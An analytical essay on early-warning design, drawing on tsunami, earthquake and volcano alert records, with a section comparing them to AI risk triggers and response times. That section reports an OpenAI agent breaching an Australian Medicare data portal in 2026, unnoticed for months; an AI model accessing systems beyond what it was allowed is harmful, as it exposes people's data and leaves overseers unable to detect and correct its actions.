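The waves turned out to be modest in Hawaii. The highest reading was 1.74 m above normal sea level at Kahului, on Maui. Hilo had 1.50 m, Haleiwa on Oahu's north shore 1.21 m, and Honolulu 0.33 m. The National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami* cites Russian reports of much higher water near the earthquake, splashing up to 19 m high.

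The British Geological Survey's *Kamchatka earthquake highlights the advances in tsunami early warning systems* (2025) reports that officials told two million people to evacuate in Japan alone. McCreery and colleagues give two million for the whole Pacific, so the figure is rough. Neither source shows how many people left.

### Did officials overstate the threat?

Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, blamed civil defence officials for sounding sirens hourly across all of Oahu and never passing on which shores were in most danger. He considered the warning centre's forecast of 3 to 10 feet (0.9 to 3 m) in exposed harbours facing north and north-west accurate. Hospitals cancelled operations, airlines cancelled flights and traffic jammed. He worried that people would take the next warning less seriously. Researchers have found mixed evidence for this effect.

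Part of this criticism doesn't fit the records. Businger wrote that the south shores saw no discernible waves, but the centre's bulletins list tsunami waves of 0.42 m at Port Allen, on the south side of Kauai, as well as the 0.33 m at Honolulu, though these were too small to do much. The centre also warned repeatedly in its bulletins that tsunamis wrap around islands and that all shores were at risk whichever way they faced, so officials who treated every coast as threatened were following its written advice.

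His point about the confusion was better supported. The officials' own list of problems includes people driving when they had no need to, and statewide alerts that crowded out local guidance. Honolulu has one evacuation zone for ordinary tsunamis and another for extreme ones, and neither the public nor the responders fully understood the difference.

People usually defend broad early warnings by pointing out that forecasters have little information. Milad Haghani and Zahra Shahhoseini, in an article that ScienceAlert republished, explain that forecasters base early messages mainly on an earthquake's location and magnitude, before anyone knows how large the tsunami is. They add that it is better to order an evacuation too early than too late, because late orders can cause panic and chaos.

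This explains the first hour well but the later afternoon less well, because by 5:10 pm the centre had readings from four deep-ocean sensors. Still, the time budget suggests that sending some people home at that point would have been risky. Telling everyone had taken 94 minutes the first time. If a correction had taken as long, it would have reached the last people at 6:44 pm, 26 minutes before the first wave, and some of them might have misheard it as an all-clear. Officials have a better chance of avoiding unnecessary evacuations if they teach people their zones in advance.

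The equipment used to send alerts can also limit how precisely a warning is targeted. That same night, the US warning centre in Alaska expected dangerous waves in only a few small pockets of Humboldt County, but it alerted phones throughout the county because the system could not target a smaller area. Waves reached about 1.2 feet (0.4 m) in Humboldt Bay and did as much as $1 million in damage up the coast in Crescent City. The geologist Lori Dengler told the Lost Coast Outpost that the American scale has one warning level for all waves from 3 feet to over 100 feet. She wanted two or three levels, as Japan has.

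### Japan in March 2011

In 2011, Japan's tsunami warnings had several levels and gave an expected wave height for each stretch of coast, but the forecast heights were far too low.

The earthquake struck at 2:46 pm on 11 March. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues the country's tsunami warnings, estimated its magnitude at 7.9 and sent a warning at 2:49 pm. The true magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the first estimate implied.

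The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains the error. The agency's quick method estimated magnitude from the strongest shaking in seismic waves that repeat about every five seconds or faster. Above about magnitude 8, a larger earthquake produces much more of the slower waves but hardly any more of these fast ones, so the estimate stops rising. Seismologists had also expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, so the estimate of 7.9 looked right.

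A better method, which uses the slow waves, needs about 15 minutes. It failed that day because the shaking exceeded the range of most of Japan's sensitive seismometers, so the agency had to wait for measurements of the sea.

| Time the heights went out | Basis | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:50 pm | Magnitude 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 3:14 pm | A buoy off Iwate | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
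| 3:31 pm | Offshore buoys | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

The buoy, about 10 km off the city of Kamaishi, recorded a sharp rise at around 3:10 pm, and the agency upgraded its warning within four minutes. The first large waves reached the coast at around 3:30 pm (Ozaki 2011, *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*). People in Miyagi therefore had about 16 minutes' notice of a wave over 10 m, but people in Iwate and Fukushima had none, because the agency gave that height for their coasts only as the water was coming in. The agency raised or widened its warnings five more times, the last at 3:20 the next morning. It got a good magnitude estimate only after the first large waves had arrived, at 3:40 pm by its own later account or 5:30 pm by Ozaki's.

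The 3:14 pm upgrade came 16 minutes before the large waves, but warnings take time to reach people. Weathernews (2011), a forecasting company, surveyed users of its website and apps and found that people in the disaster areas first received tsunami information 16.1 minutes after the earthquake, on average, or about 13 minutes after the agency's first warning. If the upgrade spread at the same speed, a typical person heard it at about 3:27 pm, three minutes before the large waves. The average delay was probably longer than the survey found, since it could reach only survivors with a working phone or computer.

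Many people may never have heard the upgrade. Warnings in 2011 went out mostly by television, radio and loudspeaker (Fortune, 2016), and the earthquake had cut the power in many places. City workers in Ishinomaki broadcast the alert eleven times before the wave arrived, but many evacuees along the coast complained that they could not hear the loudspeakers clearly.

Those people had to act on forecasts of 3 m or 6 m. Some of the region's sea walls were 8 m high, so staying behind one could have seemed sensible. The agency also announced the first small waves as they arrived, including one of 0.2 m, which may have persuaded some people that the danger had passed. About 20,000 people died or went missing. Cyranoski reported in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* that Akira Nagai, who headed the agency's earthquake and tsunami observations, acknowledged that the forecast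 "led to a slow evacuation". Nobody knows how many of the dead would have left sooner if the first forecast had been higher.

### Japan's change of wording

The agency introduced a new system on 7 March 2013. It still issues its first warning within about three minutes. But if an earthquake could be larger than the quick estimate, which is likely at around magnitude 8 and above, the agency now assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area. In the first message, it describes the wave height as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a number, and it may compare the coming wave to the one in 2011. It gives numerical heights about 15 minutes later, once it has better data.

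It also changed how it reports waves. While a major warning is in force, forecasters no longer publish wave heights of 1 m or less. They write "Currently Observing" instead, so that people don't return to the shore because the first wave was reported as small.

If the agency overestimates a tsunami, people are already on a hill when they receive the correction, but to correct an underestimate it has to reach people who have decided to stay, possibly in a blackout and with only a few minutes left. With the new first message, the agency therefore accepts more overestimates in order to avoid underestimates. AI developers follow similar reasoning when they use precautionary activation.

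Without a number, a person who lives 12 m above the sea can't tell whether "Huge" means 4 m or 20 m. But a precise height based on a poor magnitude estimate is worse than the word alone, because readers tend to take precision as a sign of confidence.

### Deep-ocean sensors and the 1986 evacuation

An earthquake's magnitude is a poor guide to the size of the tsunami, even when forecasters measure it correctly. The size of the wave depends on how much water the seabed pushes up, and two earthquakes of the same magnitude can move very different amounts.

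In 1986, after an earthquake off Alaska's Aleutian Islands, officials in Hawaii ordered a major evacuation. The tsunami arrived when forecasters had predicted but caused no flooding. The evacuation gridlocked roads and closed businesses, and Haghani and Shahhoseini estimate that it cost the state A$63 million. Warning centres at the time used simple tables that matched an earthquake's size and location to an alert level, based on worst-case assumptions. Forecasters had no way to measure the wave in the open ocean.

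The United States started a programme to do that the following year. Its sensors, known as DART, sit on the deep seabed and measure the pressure of the water above them. An extra metre of water adds about a tenth of an atmosphere. Ordinary wind waves are too short to affect the pressure several kilometres down, but a tsunami moves the whole column of water, so it shows up clearly. The sensor sends its reading to a surface buoy, which relays it by satellite.

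Forecasters start with a rough model of how the seabed moved. They adjust it until the wave it predicts at each sensor matches the wave recorded there, then use the adjusted model to estimate the wave height at each harbour. In 2025 the Honolulu centre used five sensors in the north-west Pacific for its final forecast. According to Businger, forecasts that include such data usually come within 10% to 20% of the observed height.

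The first sensor reading is the most valuable because it confirms that there is a tsunami. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC* lists the 0.9 m reading as the confirmation of a major tsunami. Unlike its predecessors in 1986, the centre had this measurement when it issued the warning for Hawaii. Hawaii evacuated, but still saw little flooding. Measurement can prevent alarms when there is no sizeable tsunami, but a wave of one to three metres is dangerous in some harbours and harmless in others.

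Distance limits how much these sensors can help. The nearest one recorded the Kamchatka wave 38 minutes after the earthquake, more than five hours before the wave reached Hawaii. In Japan in 2011, a 38-minute wait would have lasted until 3:24 pm, six minutes before the large waves. The agency had seabed pressure gauges farther out than its buoys that day, but it had no procedure for using them to update a warning. It could not create one in the half hour available, though doing so in advance would have been easy.

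Early estimates remain weak even for distant coasts. *The 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami Event* (Jamelot, Sarret and colleagues, 2026), a review by French Polynesia's warning centre, still lists early assessment of a tsunami's source among the gaps.

### Waiting buys accuracy and spends lead time

Hawaii's forecasters had time to wait for better data, but Japan's did not. Hawaii's could decide as late as 3:36 pm, an hour and a half after the first sensor reading. For Japan, suppose that telling people took 13 minutes, as the survey implies, and that reaching high ground took 15. Counting back from 3:30 pm, the latest time to decide would have been 3:02 pm, eight minutes before the buoy showed anything. Evidence that could correct the forecast would have come too late, so the first message had to allow for the worst case.

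Under the cost-loss rule, waiting improves the estimate of *p* but reduces *L*. Waiting is worthwhile only if the next reading could change the decision and will arrive before the latest decision time.

The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from earthquake early warning, which gives people less than a minute or so to act. These systems detect an earthquake near its source and send an alert that travels faster than the shaking. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates the longest warning such a system could give. A large earthquake starts the same way as a small one and takes time to grow, so nobody can know at the start how strong the shaking will become.

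In one scenario, a rupture begins off northern California and runs south along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco, growing to magnitude 8. This is close to the best case for the city, because the rupture starts far away. Twenty seconds in, the earthquake is already magnitude 7, but the system still forecasts only light shaking in San Francisco. It can't forecast very strong shaking there until 67 seconds in, which leaves about 8 seconds of warning. A user who asks for an alert at the first sign of light shaking gets 48 seconds.

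Real systems would do worse, because the calculation assumes instant detection and delivery. Minson and colleagues give the example of a user who needs 3 seconds to act and a system that takes 2 seconds to process and deliver an alert. Any warning under 5 seconds is useless to that user.

Many early alerts prove unnecessary, because most such earthquakes stop growing before they do any harm. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) estimated how common these unnecessary alerts are. They simulated ten million earthquakes across California and assumed a warning system with perfect information about each one's size and location. The shaking at a given spot still varied by about a factor of two from the forecast, as it does in reality. They then varied how likely damaging shaking had to be before the system sent an alert.

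| Probability required for an alert | Damaging earthquakes that got an alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

The rule in the middle row, alerting whenever damage is more likely than not, misses a surprising 72% of the damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that were forecast to be harmless.

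The best alert threshold depends on what the response costs. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds. If the damage avoided is worth 100 times the cost of acting, a 50% threshold cuts the total cost of earthquakes by 28%. A 5% threshold cuts it by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are then false. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor can cost more than $250 million, so a plant's operator might reasonably ignore such alerts.

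A lower alert threshold gives extra warning time to people farther from the epicentre, but almost none to people very close to it. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, a replay of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, compared three alert thresholds for the magnitude 7.8 shock. Very close to the epicentre, the alerts arrived at almost the same time whichever threshold was used.

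A designer can therefore get more warning time by accepting weaker evidence, which is reasonable if the first response does little harm when the alarm is false. For an AI developer, restricting who can use a new model for a few weeks is probably more like getting under the desk, while cancelling the model is more like shutting down the reactor.

### The matching budget for AI

No published record follows one AI danger from detection to full protection the way Hawaii's officials logged their tsunami response that afternoon. But delays in the separate steps have been documented.

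| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | OpenAI's halt on a job's model output | 35 seconds from the order |
| Report | New York's law, from January 2027 | Up to 72 hours |
| Report | California's law | Up to 15 days |
| Notice and tell | Breach of an Australian government data portal | Two to four months |
| Repair | Software flaws that Anthropic's AI found | 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported after seven months |

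OpenAI gave the 35-second figure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it is counted from when somebody gives the order, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop. The figure also covers only jobs on OpenAI's own systems, and halting those cannot recall a stolen model or undo a break-in.

The Australian case shows how long the earlier steps can take. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. A more damaging breach with the same delay would have left the people affected unable to protect themselves for at least two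 months. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days would shorten only the delay between a company noticing an incident and reporting it.

Repair appears to be the slowest step. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws it finds to the volunteers and firms who maintain open-source software, and keeps a public ledger of them. The figures in the table come from a review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which Poireault (2026) covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked as fixed.

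The gap was also widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes between early September and early November. Most findings had not even reached a maintainer, because someone must first check that they are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. By October, it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that 6,376 of almost 38,000 had been reviewed, so the number waiting for review had grown from roughly 23,000 to more than 31,000.

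These figures probably make repair look slower than it is. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), so the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. The records also seem to lag behind the work. Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 open-source findings, or 12%, by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Clearing the reported flaws would take some 13 years at the average rate up to early November, about 31 fixes a month, but less than a year at November's apparent rate of about 400. The actual time may well be nearer the second figure, but that is still months, compared with seconds for a halt and days for a report.

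Not every unfixed flaw is an emergency, either. VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had used. If anyone could reliably identify the few flaws that matter, a maintainer with limited time would do best to fix those.

Finding more flaws does little for safety while checking and repair are this slow, just as another ocean sensor would not have made Hawaii's sirens sound sooner. Faster discovery can even shorten lead time, because publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, although a disclosure deadline also puts pressure on maintainers to act. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for its more serious findings in January 2027. If a repair took 45 days, the flaw would be public for 15 days before the repair was ready.

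Unlike a tsunami centre, an AI developer can delay the hazard it warns about. A company can add lead time by giving a model to defenders before releasing it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. The extra time runs out when a competitor releases a comparable model or somebody steals the original. A cyber trigger therefore has to fire months before that point, so that other people have time to finish their repairs.

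## Setting the levels and deciding when to raise them: volcano alerts

A tsunami warning is resolved within a day or so, but a volcano can be restless for months or decades before scientists know whether it will erupt. Rising magma often stalls and cools underground, and the earthquakes it causes can look just like those before an eruption. Volcanologists therefore use scales with several levels, so that officials can prepare in stages while the outcome is still uncertain. Whoever designs a scale has to decide how many levels it needs, what evidence should raise or lower the alert, and who should make the change.

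### What a volcano alert scale contains

Winson and colleagues, who compared the scales of eleven countries in 2014, found that most combine several of these ingredients:

- signs, such as more earthquakes, swelling ground or escaping gas;
- the volcano's status in one line, such as "minor eruption in progress";
- recommended action, such as staying outside a given radius;
- a time scale, in days, weeks or months;
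- a number or a colour.

Green usually means normal and red means the greatest danger. In most countries a higher number means greater danger, but in a few Level 1 is the most severe.

Countries disagree most about whether alert levels should recommend action. The United States and New Zealand use levels that describe the volcano and leave the response to others, while Japan and Indonesia tie each level to actions people should take. There is no international standard for alerts to people on the ground. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, a notice from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), gives the reasons: volcanoes behave differently, some have far better instruments than others, and colours don't mean the same thing everywhere.

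Aviation is the exception. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, and lost power in all four engines. It fell 4 km before the crew restarted them. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) quotes an email from the scientist who then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. At the next staff meeting, specialists in earthquakes, ash and mudflows expanded it into a grid of six rows and six columns. The observatory then went back to four colours, which airlines now use worldwide. The grid would have had more stages than responses, the same fault as WHO's six pandemic phases, because pilots can only respond to ash by flying around it.

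### Pinatubo's five levels

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. Many people nearby did not know it was a volcano. Scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) and the US Geological Survey (USGS) had no record of how it had behaved before earlier eruptions, so they decided they could not promise a prediction. On 13 May they introduced a scale of unrest instead. The table condenses the version in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, the team's own account by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues.

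| Level | Signs | Interpretation | Date in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent | – |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues | 5 June |
| 4 | Intense unrest, including continuous tremor | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June |
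| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June |

None of the signs was defined by a number, so the scientists had to judge what counted as "moderate" or "intense". On the evening of 3 June they discussed raising the alert to Level 3 but decided to wait, because the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks. They raised it two days later, partly because of a false report of a new lava spine. They moved to Level 5 on 9 June because observers mistakenly thought they had seen a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and rock.

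Large explosions began on 12 June, a week after Level 3, and the eruption peaked on 15 June. Civil defence officials and military commanders had loosely tied their plans to the alert levels, which prompted most of the evacuations. About 25,000 people had left by 9 June. On 10 June another 14,500 left Clark Air Base, a large American base nearby, and the mayor of the neighbouring city accused the Americans of "causing panic". Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 people escaped certain death. Between 200 and 300 people died, about 180 of them when roofs collapsed under rain-soaked ash. The scientists had treated ash as more of a nuisance than a deadly hazard.

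The time scale caused the most trouble. The scientists chose "possible within 2 weeks" to mean that an eruption might happen in that period. Journalists first took it to mean that an eruption would happen in exactly two weeks, and later that one would happen within two weeks. When 24 hours passed after Level 4 without an explosion, reporters complained that the prediction was wrong. One military commander thought he had 24 hours to evacuate. In December 1992 PHIVOLCS changed the wording to "days to weeks" for Level 3 and "hours to days" for Level 4.

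Some people never received the warning. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 people afterwards and found that 29% had learned of the danger only by seeing the explosions on 12 June (*People's Response to Eruption Warning*).

Looking back, the Pinatubo scientists wished they had worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation plans. Unrest began to escalate only days after they had finished their hazard map and briefings. But the two mistaken reports were harmless only because the volcano erupted a few days later. The team says Pinatubo followed an unusually direct and rapid course, so it would be unwise to base a policy for every volcano on this one.

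### How often the level rose before the eruption

Winson and colleagues compiled a broader record, starting with 291 eruptions at 133 volcanoes. They kept only those with complete alert records, which left 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. For each one, they compared the date the eruption began with the alert levels during the eruption and the 30 days before it.

| Pattern | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
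|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It never rose | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high at the start | 10 | 5% |

If both "almost" and "timely" count as successes, the total is 38 of 194 eruptions, which Winson and colleagues round down to 19% and call disconcertingly low.

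Winson and colleagues also give a success rate of 55%, which is for alerts rather than eruptions. It leaves out the 75 missed eruptions because they had no alert to judge, which raises the rate from 19% to 32% (38 of 119). It then adds the alerts in which an observatory raised the level and later lowered it without an eruption. These made up a third of all alerts, or about 59, and they count every one as appropriate because the volcano was restless. This gives 97 successes among 178 alerts.

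The 55% is useful to a volcanologist who wants to know whether alerts matched the state of the volcano. People who live on its slopes have more use for the 19%, because correct alerts about harmless unrest don't help them if an eruption comes without warning.

Larger eruptions had better warnings, probably because they tend to follow longer and stronger unrest. The Volcanic Explosivity Index ranks eruptions by size from 0 to 8. For eruptions of size 2 or below, 3% of alerts were timely, compared with 12% at size 3. About 30% of eruptions of size 3 and above had an appropriate alert. Only six eruptions were larger than size 3. About a third of those had timely alerts, a third had late ones and a third had none, but six is too few to draw firm conclusions about the largest eruptions.

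Better monitoring also helped, though unevenly. The share of eruptions with an appropriate alert was 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 43% at those with three or four plus satellite positioning and gas measurements, and about 50% at the four volcanoes with the densest networks. The researchers had to use each volcano's latest monitoring level, so an eruption missed before the instruments were installed counts as a failure at a well-monitored volcano. The true benefit of monitoring may therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

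### Should observatories raise levels more freely?

Winson and colleagues advised observatories not to worry too much about raising alerts early, because only 5 alerts were premature, while 151 eruptions had a late alert or none.

That comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, because it counts an alert as premature only if an eruption followed. A hotel owner would call an alert a false alarm if there was unrest but no eruption, and there were about 59 of those. Too little warning is still more common, but by 151 to 59 rather than 30 to 1.

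The eruptions that lacked warnings were also mostly small. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were of size 2 or below, and some of these were steam explosions with few or no detectable signs beforehand. If an observatory detects no signs, being more willing to raise the level doesn't help, unless it keeps the level raised all the time.

More seriously, nobody counted the unrest that didn't lead to an alert. Winson and colleagues say that many slight disturbances get no alert. If observatories lowered the threshold, some of these would trigger alerts, and most would probably end without an eruption. To judge the advice, we need to know how many extra false alarms would come with each extra success, and we can't work that out from these data.

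In *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, Takagi and Yamasato reviewed 69 periods of unrest at Japanese volcanoes between December 2007 and March 2025 for the Japan Meteorological Agency, which sets the country's volcano levels. They found 14 hits, 45 false alarms and 10 misses.

| | Eleven countries, 1990–2013 | Japan, 2007–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eruptions with an alert beforehand | 38 of 194 (20%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
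| Advance alerts with no eruption | About 59 of 102 (58%) | 45 of 59 (76%) |

Japan warned of a much larger share of its eruptions and had more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold for raising alerts. Some of the difference must come from better instruments. The comparison is also only approximate, because Takagi and Yamasato counted periods of unrest, while Winson and colleagues counted eruptions.

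Takagi and Yamasato summarise the Japanese record with a "threat score", which is hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses. The score is 0.20, which they describe as consistent with the worldwide 19%. But Winson and colleagues' 19% doesn't count false alarms. The equivalent worldwide score would be about 0.15, and it would be low mainly because of misses, whereas Japan's is low mainly because of false alarms. An official couldn't tell from the score alone whether to reduce misses or false alarms.

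Most of Japan's false alarms caused little disruption. The agency issued Level 2, which keeps people away from the crater, 95 times. It issued Levels 4 and 5, which affect residential areas, only twice each. About a quarter of the warnings (14 of 59) came before an eruption, so by the cost-loss rule, closing a crater path is worthwhile if the disruption is less than about a quarter of the loss it would prevent in an eruption. A path closure easily meets that test when hikers' lives are at stake. Evacuating a city on the same odds would be much harder to justify, as the French authorities learned when they evacuated part of Guadeloupe in 1976. The advice to raise levels freely therefore seems right for low alert levels but doubtful for high ones.

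### Finding a number for the threshold

Japan has also gone further than most countries in replacing words such as "moderate" with numbers. Takagi and Yamasato give the example of a volcano that has erupted three times, with 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes on the busiest day before each eruption. The agency would set the threshold for Level 2 at 30 a day, the lowest of the three, so that a repeat of the earthquakes before any of those eruptions would trigger a warning. It would keep the threshold at 30 even if the volcano had once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, and accept that such a day would cause a false alarm.

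Nobody has observed an eruption at about half of the volcanoes with alert levels. For these volcanoes, the agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano. If there is no good match, it uses the most extreme reading from past unrest. For example, if a volcano's record is 100 earthquakes in a day, the agency raises the alert to Level 2 when the daily count reaches 100 again.

These methods work only if the next eruption resembles the last. Mount Ontake erupted in September 2014 while at Level 1, and 63 people died. The warning signs were weaker than those before its previous eruption in 2007, so they did not meet the agency's criteria. Japan then re-examined the criteria for every volcano and began publishing them in 2016.

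Mount Asama erupted twice without warning in August 2019, although it had had an observatory since 1911. Before its earlier eruptions since 2000, the ground had swelled and gas and earthquakes had increased. This time, scientists noticed only afterwards that one type of earthquake had nearly stopped, from about 30 a day to between 0 and 6, while another type had become more common. They think part of the volcano's vent was blocked, so gas could not escape and pressure built up. New criteria based on this pattern would have given 75 hours' warning of the first eruption. But the agency found the cut-offs by trial and error using the same two eruptions, so this result does not show that the criteria would predict future ones.

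AI developers have no past catastrophe to help them set a threshold, much like volcanologists monitoring a volcano that has never erupted. They can still choose a background level and measure changes from it, as the Japanese agency does. OpenAI did roughly this when it compared models' help with biology to that of the tools available in 2021. Developers should also expect their first tests to miss something, and publish them so that outsiders can find the gaps sooner.

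### Scientists, officials and the power to act

Paolo Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), thinks that scientists should not set alert levels at all. In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017), he argues that the sole purpose of a level is to trigger an action, because human actions change in steps and volcanoes do not. A scientist who raises a level is therefore making a decision for society, usually without the mandate or expertise to do so. Vague criteria make this worse. If two levels are distinguished only by "slight" and "moderate" unrest, a scientist who knows that the higher level will close hotels can hardly avoid considering the closures when choosing between them.

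Winson and colleagues advise raising alert levels "freely" so that people can take protective action. Papale cites this advice as an example of the problem because of the reason they give for it.

Papale would have scientists publish probabilities, with their uncertainty, and update them as data come in. Elected officials, helped by engineers, economists and other experts, would decide beforehand what probability justifies closing a road or evacuating a town. This divides the cost-loss rule between the two groups, with volcanologists estimating *p* and officials responsible for *C* and *L*. Officials could even call their cut-offs alert levels. Papale is mainly concerned with places like Naples, and he makes exceptions for aviation and for thinly populated volcanoes, where acting costs so little that a small probability is enough to justify it.

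The strongest objection to this comes from Pinatubo. On 17 May 1991, the scientists showed civil defence and air base officials a probability tree, a diagram that gave the chance of each possible outcome. Punongbayan and colleagues judged it too technical for most people and worried that its numbers, which were subjective estimates, made the scientists look better informed than they were. They never learned whether anybody used it. Officials understood the five alert levels well enough to order evacuations based on them, even when they missed the finer points.

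Fearnley and Beaven base their reply to Papale on 93 interviews, conducted from 2007 to 2009, with scientists at the five USGS volcano observatories and people who use their alerts. One manager called an alert level "a shorthand" and an "excuse" to start talking to busy people. When an observatory changes the level, its staff phone the main agencies in a set order and explain why. The agencies learn much of the useful information from those calls, including how worried the scientists are. Fearnley and Beaven conclude that scientists can't stick to pure science in such conversations and shouldn't try.

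Fearnley and Beaven's interviews do support Papale on one point. Some users said that observatories hesitated to issue alerts because a change of level counts as a formal warning under US law. These users would have preferred to get information early, even if it was uncertain. Fearnley and Beaven accept that levels put scientists in an awkward position, but they blame the use of a simple scale to manage a complicated situation.

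Papale accepts that officials can have alert levels, and Fearnley and Beaven want scientists to explain their uncertainty, so the remaining disagreement is over who chooses the cut-offs. Japan's method is a reasonable answer. Before a crisis, local councils of officials, volcanologists and forecasters agree on the likely course of an eruption, the danger zones and what people should do at each level. During the crisis, the forecasters apply published criteria. Because officials helped to write the rules, the forecasters have much less to decide alone, though Papale regards Japan as an extreme case of scientists making public decisions. The method is weakest when a volcano does something the council never considered, as at Ontake.

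The eruption of Whakaari, or White Island, in New Zealand shows what can happen when an alert level isn't tied to any action. The country's scale runs from 0 to 5 and describes only the state of the volcano. On 18 November 2019, GNS Science, the national geological agency, raised Whakaari from Level 1 to Level 2, "moderate to heightened" unrest, the highest level short of an eruption. Tour companies kept taking visitors to the crater. The volcano erupted on 9 December with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

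This alert would probably count as a success by Winson and colleagues' method, since the level rose three weeks before the eruption and stayed up. But the scientists' task was to describe the volcano, the island was privately owned, and the tour operators decided for themselves whether to go. The courts later struggled to settle who was responsible. In 2023, a judge convicted the company that held the island of failing in its safety duties. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2025, finding that the company had licensed access to the island but did not control what happened there. A single rule agreed in advance, such as "at Level 2, the harbourmaster stops landings", would have protected the visitors more than a better forecast.

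### Lowering a level, and unrest that does not end

Lowering an alert level too soon can be as deadly as raising it too late. Earthquakes sometimes die down shortly before an eruption because the magma is so close to the surface that it can rise without breaking rock. The Pinatubo scale therefore required scientists to wait after activity fell, for a week before going from Level 4 to Level 3 and for 72 hours before going from Level 3 to Level 2. The 1992 revision lengthened both waits to two weeks. Asama's new rules keep Level 2 for about a month after the last warning sign, which would have covered the second eruption in August 2019 even though some of the signs were absent.

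Keeping an alert level up for too long can also reduce public trust. In July 1992 a dome of lava began to grow inside Pinatubo's crater. This was technically an eruption, so the scientists raised the alert to Level 5 and kept it there for almost five months, though people living nearby could see nothing happening. Punongbayan and colleagues believe this probably lost them some of the trust they had earned in 1991. They had always meant Level 5 for large explosions but had not said so in the scale. In the revised scale, dome growth raises the alert only to Level 4.

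At some Japanese volcanoes, a raised alert level has become almost normal. In the period that Takagi and Yamasato studied, Satsuma-Iojima was under a warning for 3,933 days, nearly eleven years, and erupted on six of those days. Takagi and Yamasato suspect that officials are too slow to lift warnings at volcanoes that seldom erupt, perhaps because officials have little experience of how unrest there ends.

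Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic depression on the western edge of Naples, is the hardest current case. The ground there slowly rises and sinks, and the present unrest has been continuous since November 2005, according to Cronache della Campania (2025). Italy uses four alert colours, and the national civil protection department, rather than the volcanologists, chooses between them on the advice of a scientific commission. It raised Campi Flegrei from green to yellow in 2012, and VolcanoDB's *Campi Flegrei* lists it as still yellow in May 2026. About 500,000 people live in the zone that officials would have to evacuate for an eruption.

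The government came close to raising the Campi Flegrei alert from yellow to orange in 2023. ANSA's *Level of alert in Campi Flegrei may have to be raised* (2023) reports that the civil protection minister, Nello Musumeci, told parliament in November that the commission wanted preparations for a quick move above yellow. Euronews (2023) reported that by late December the authorities had discussed moving to orange and dropped the idea, to the relief of the tourist trade. The episode shows that giving officials the final say, as Papale recommends, only changes who faces the economic pressure, though it does not show that tourism decided the matter.

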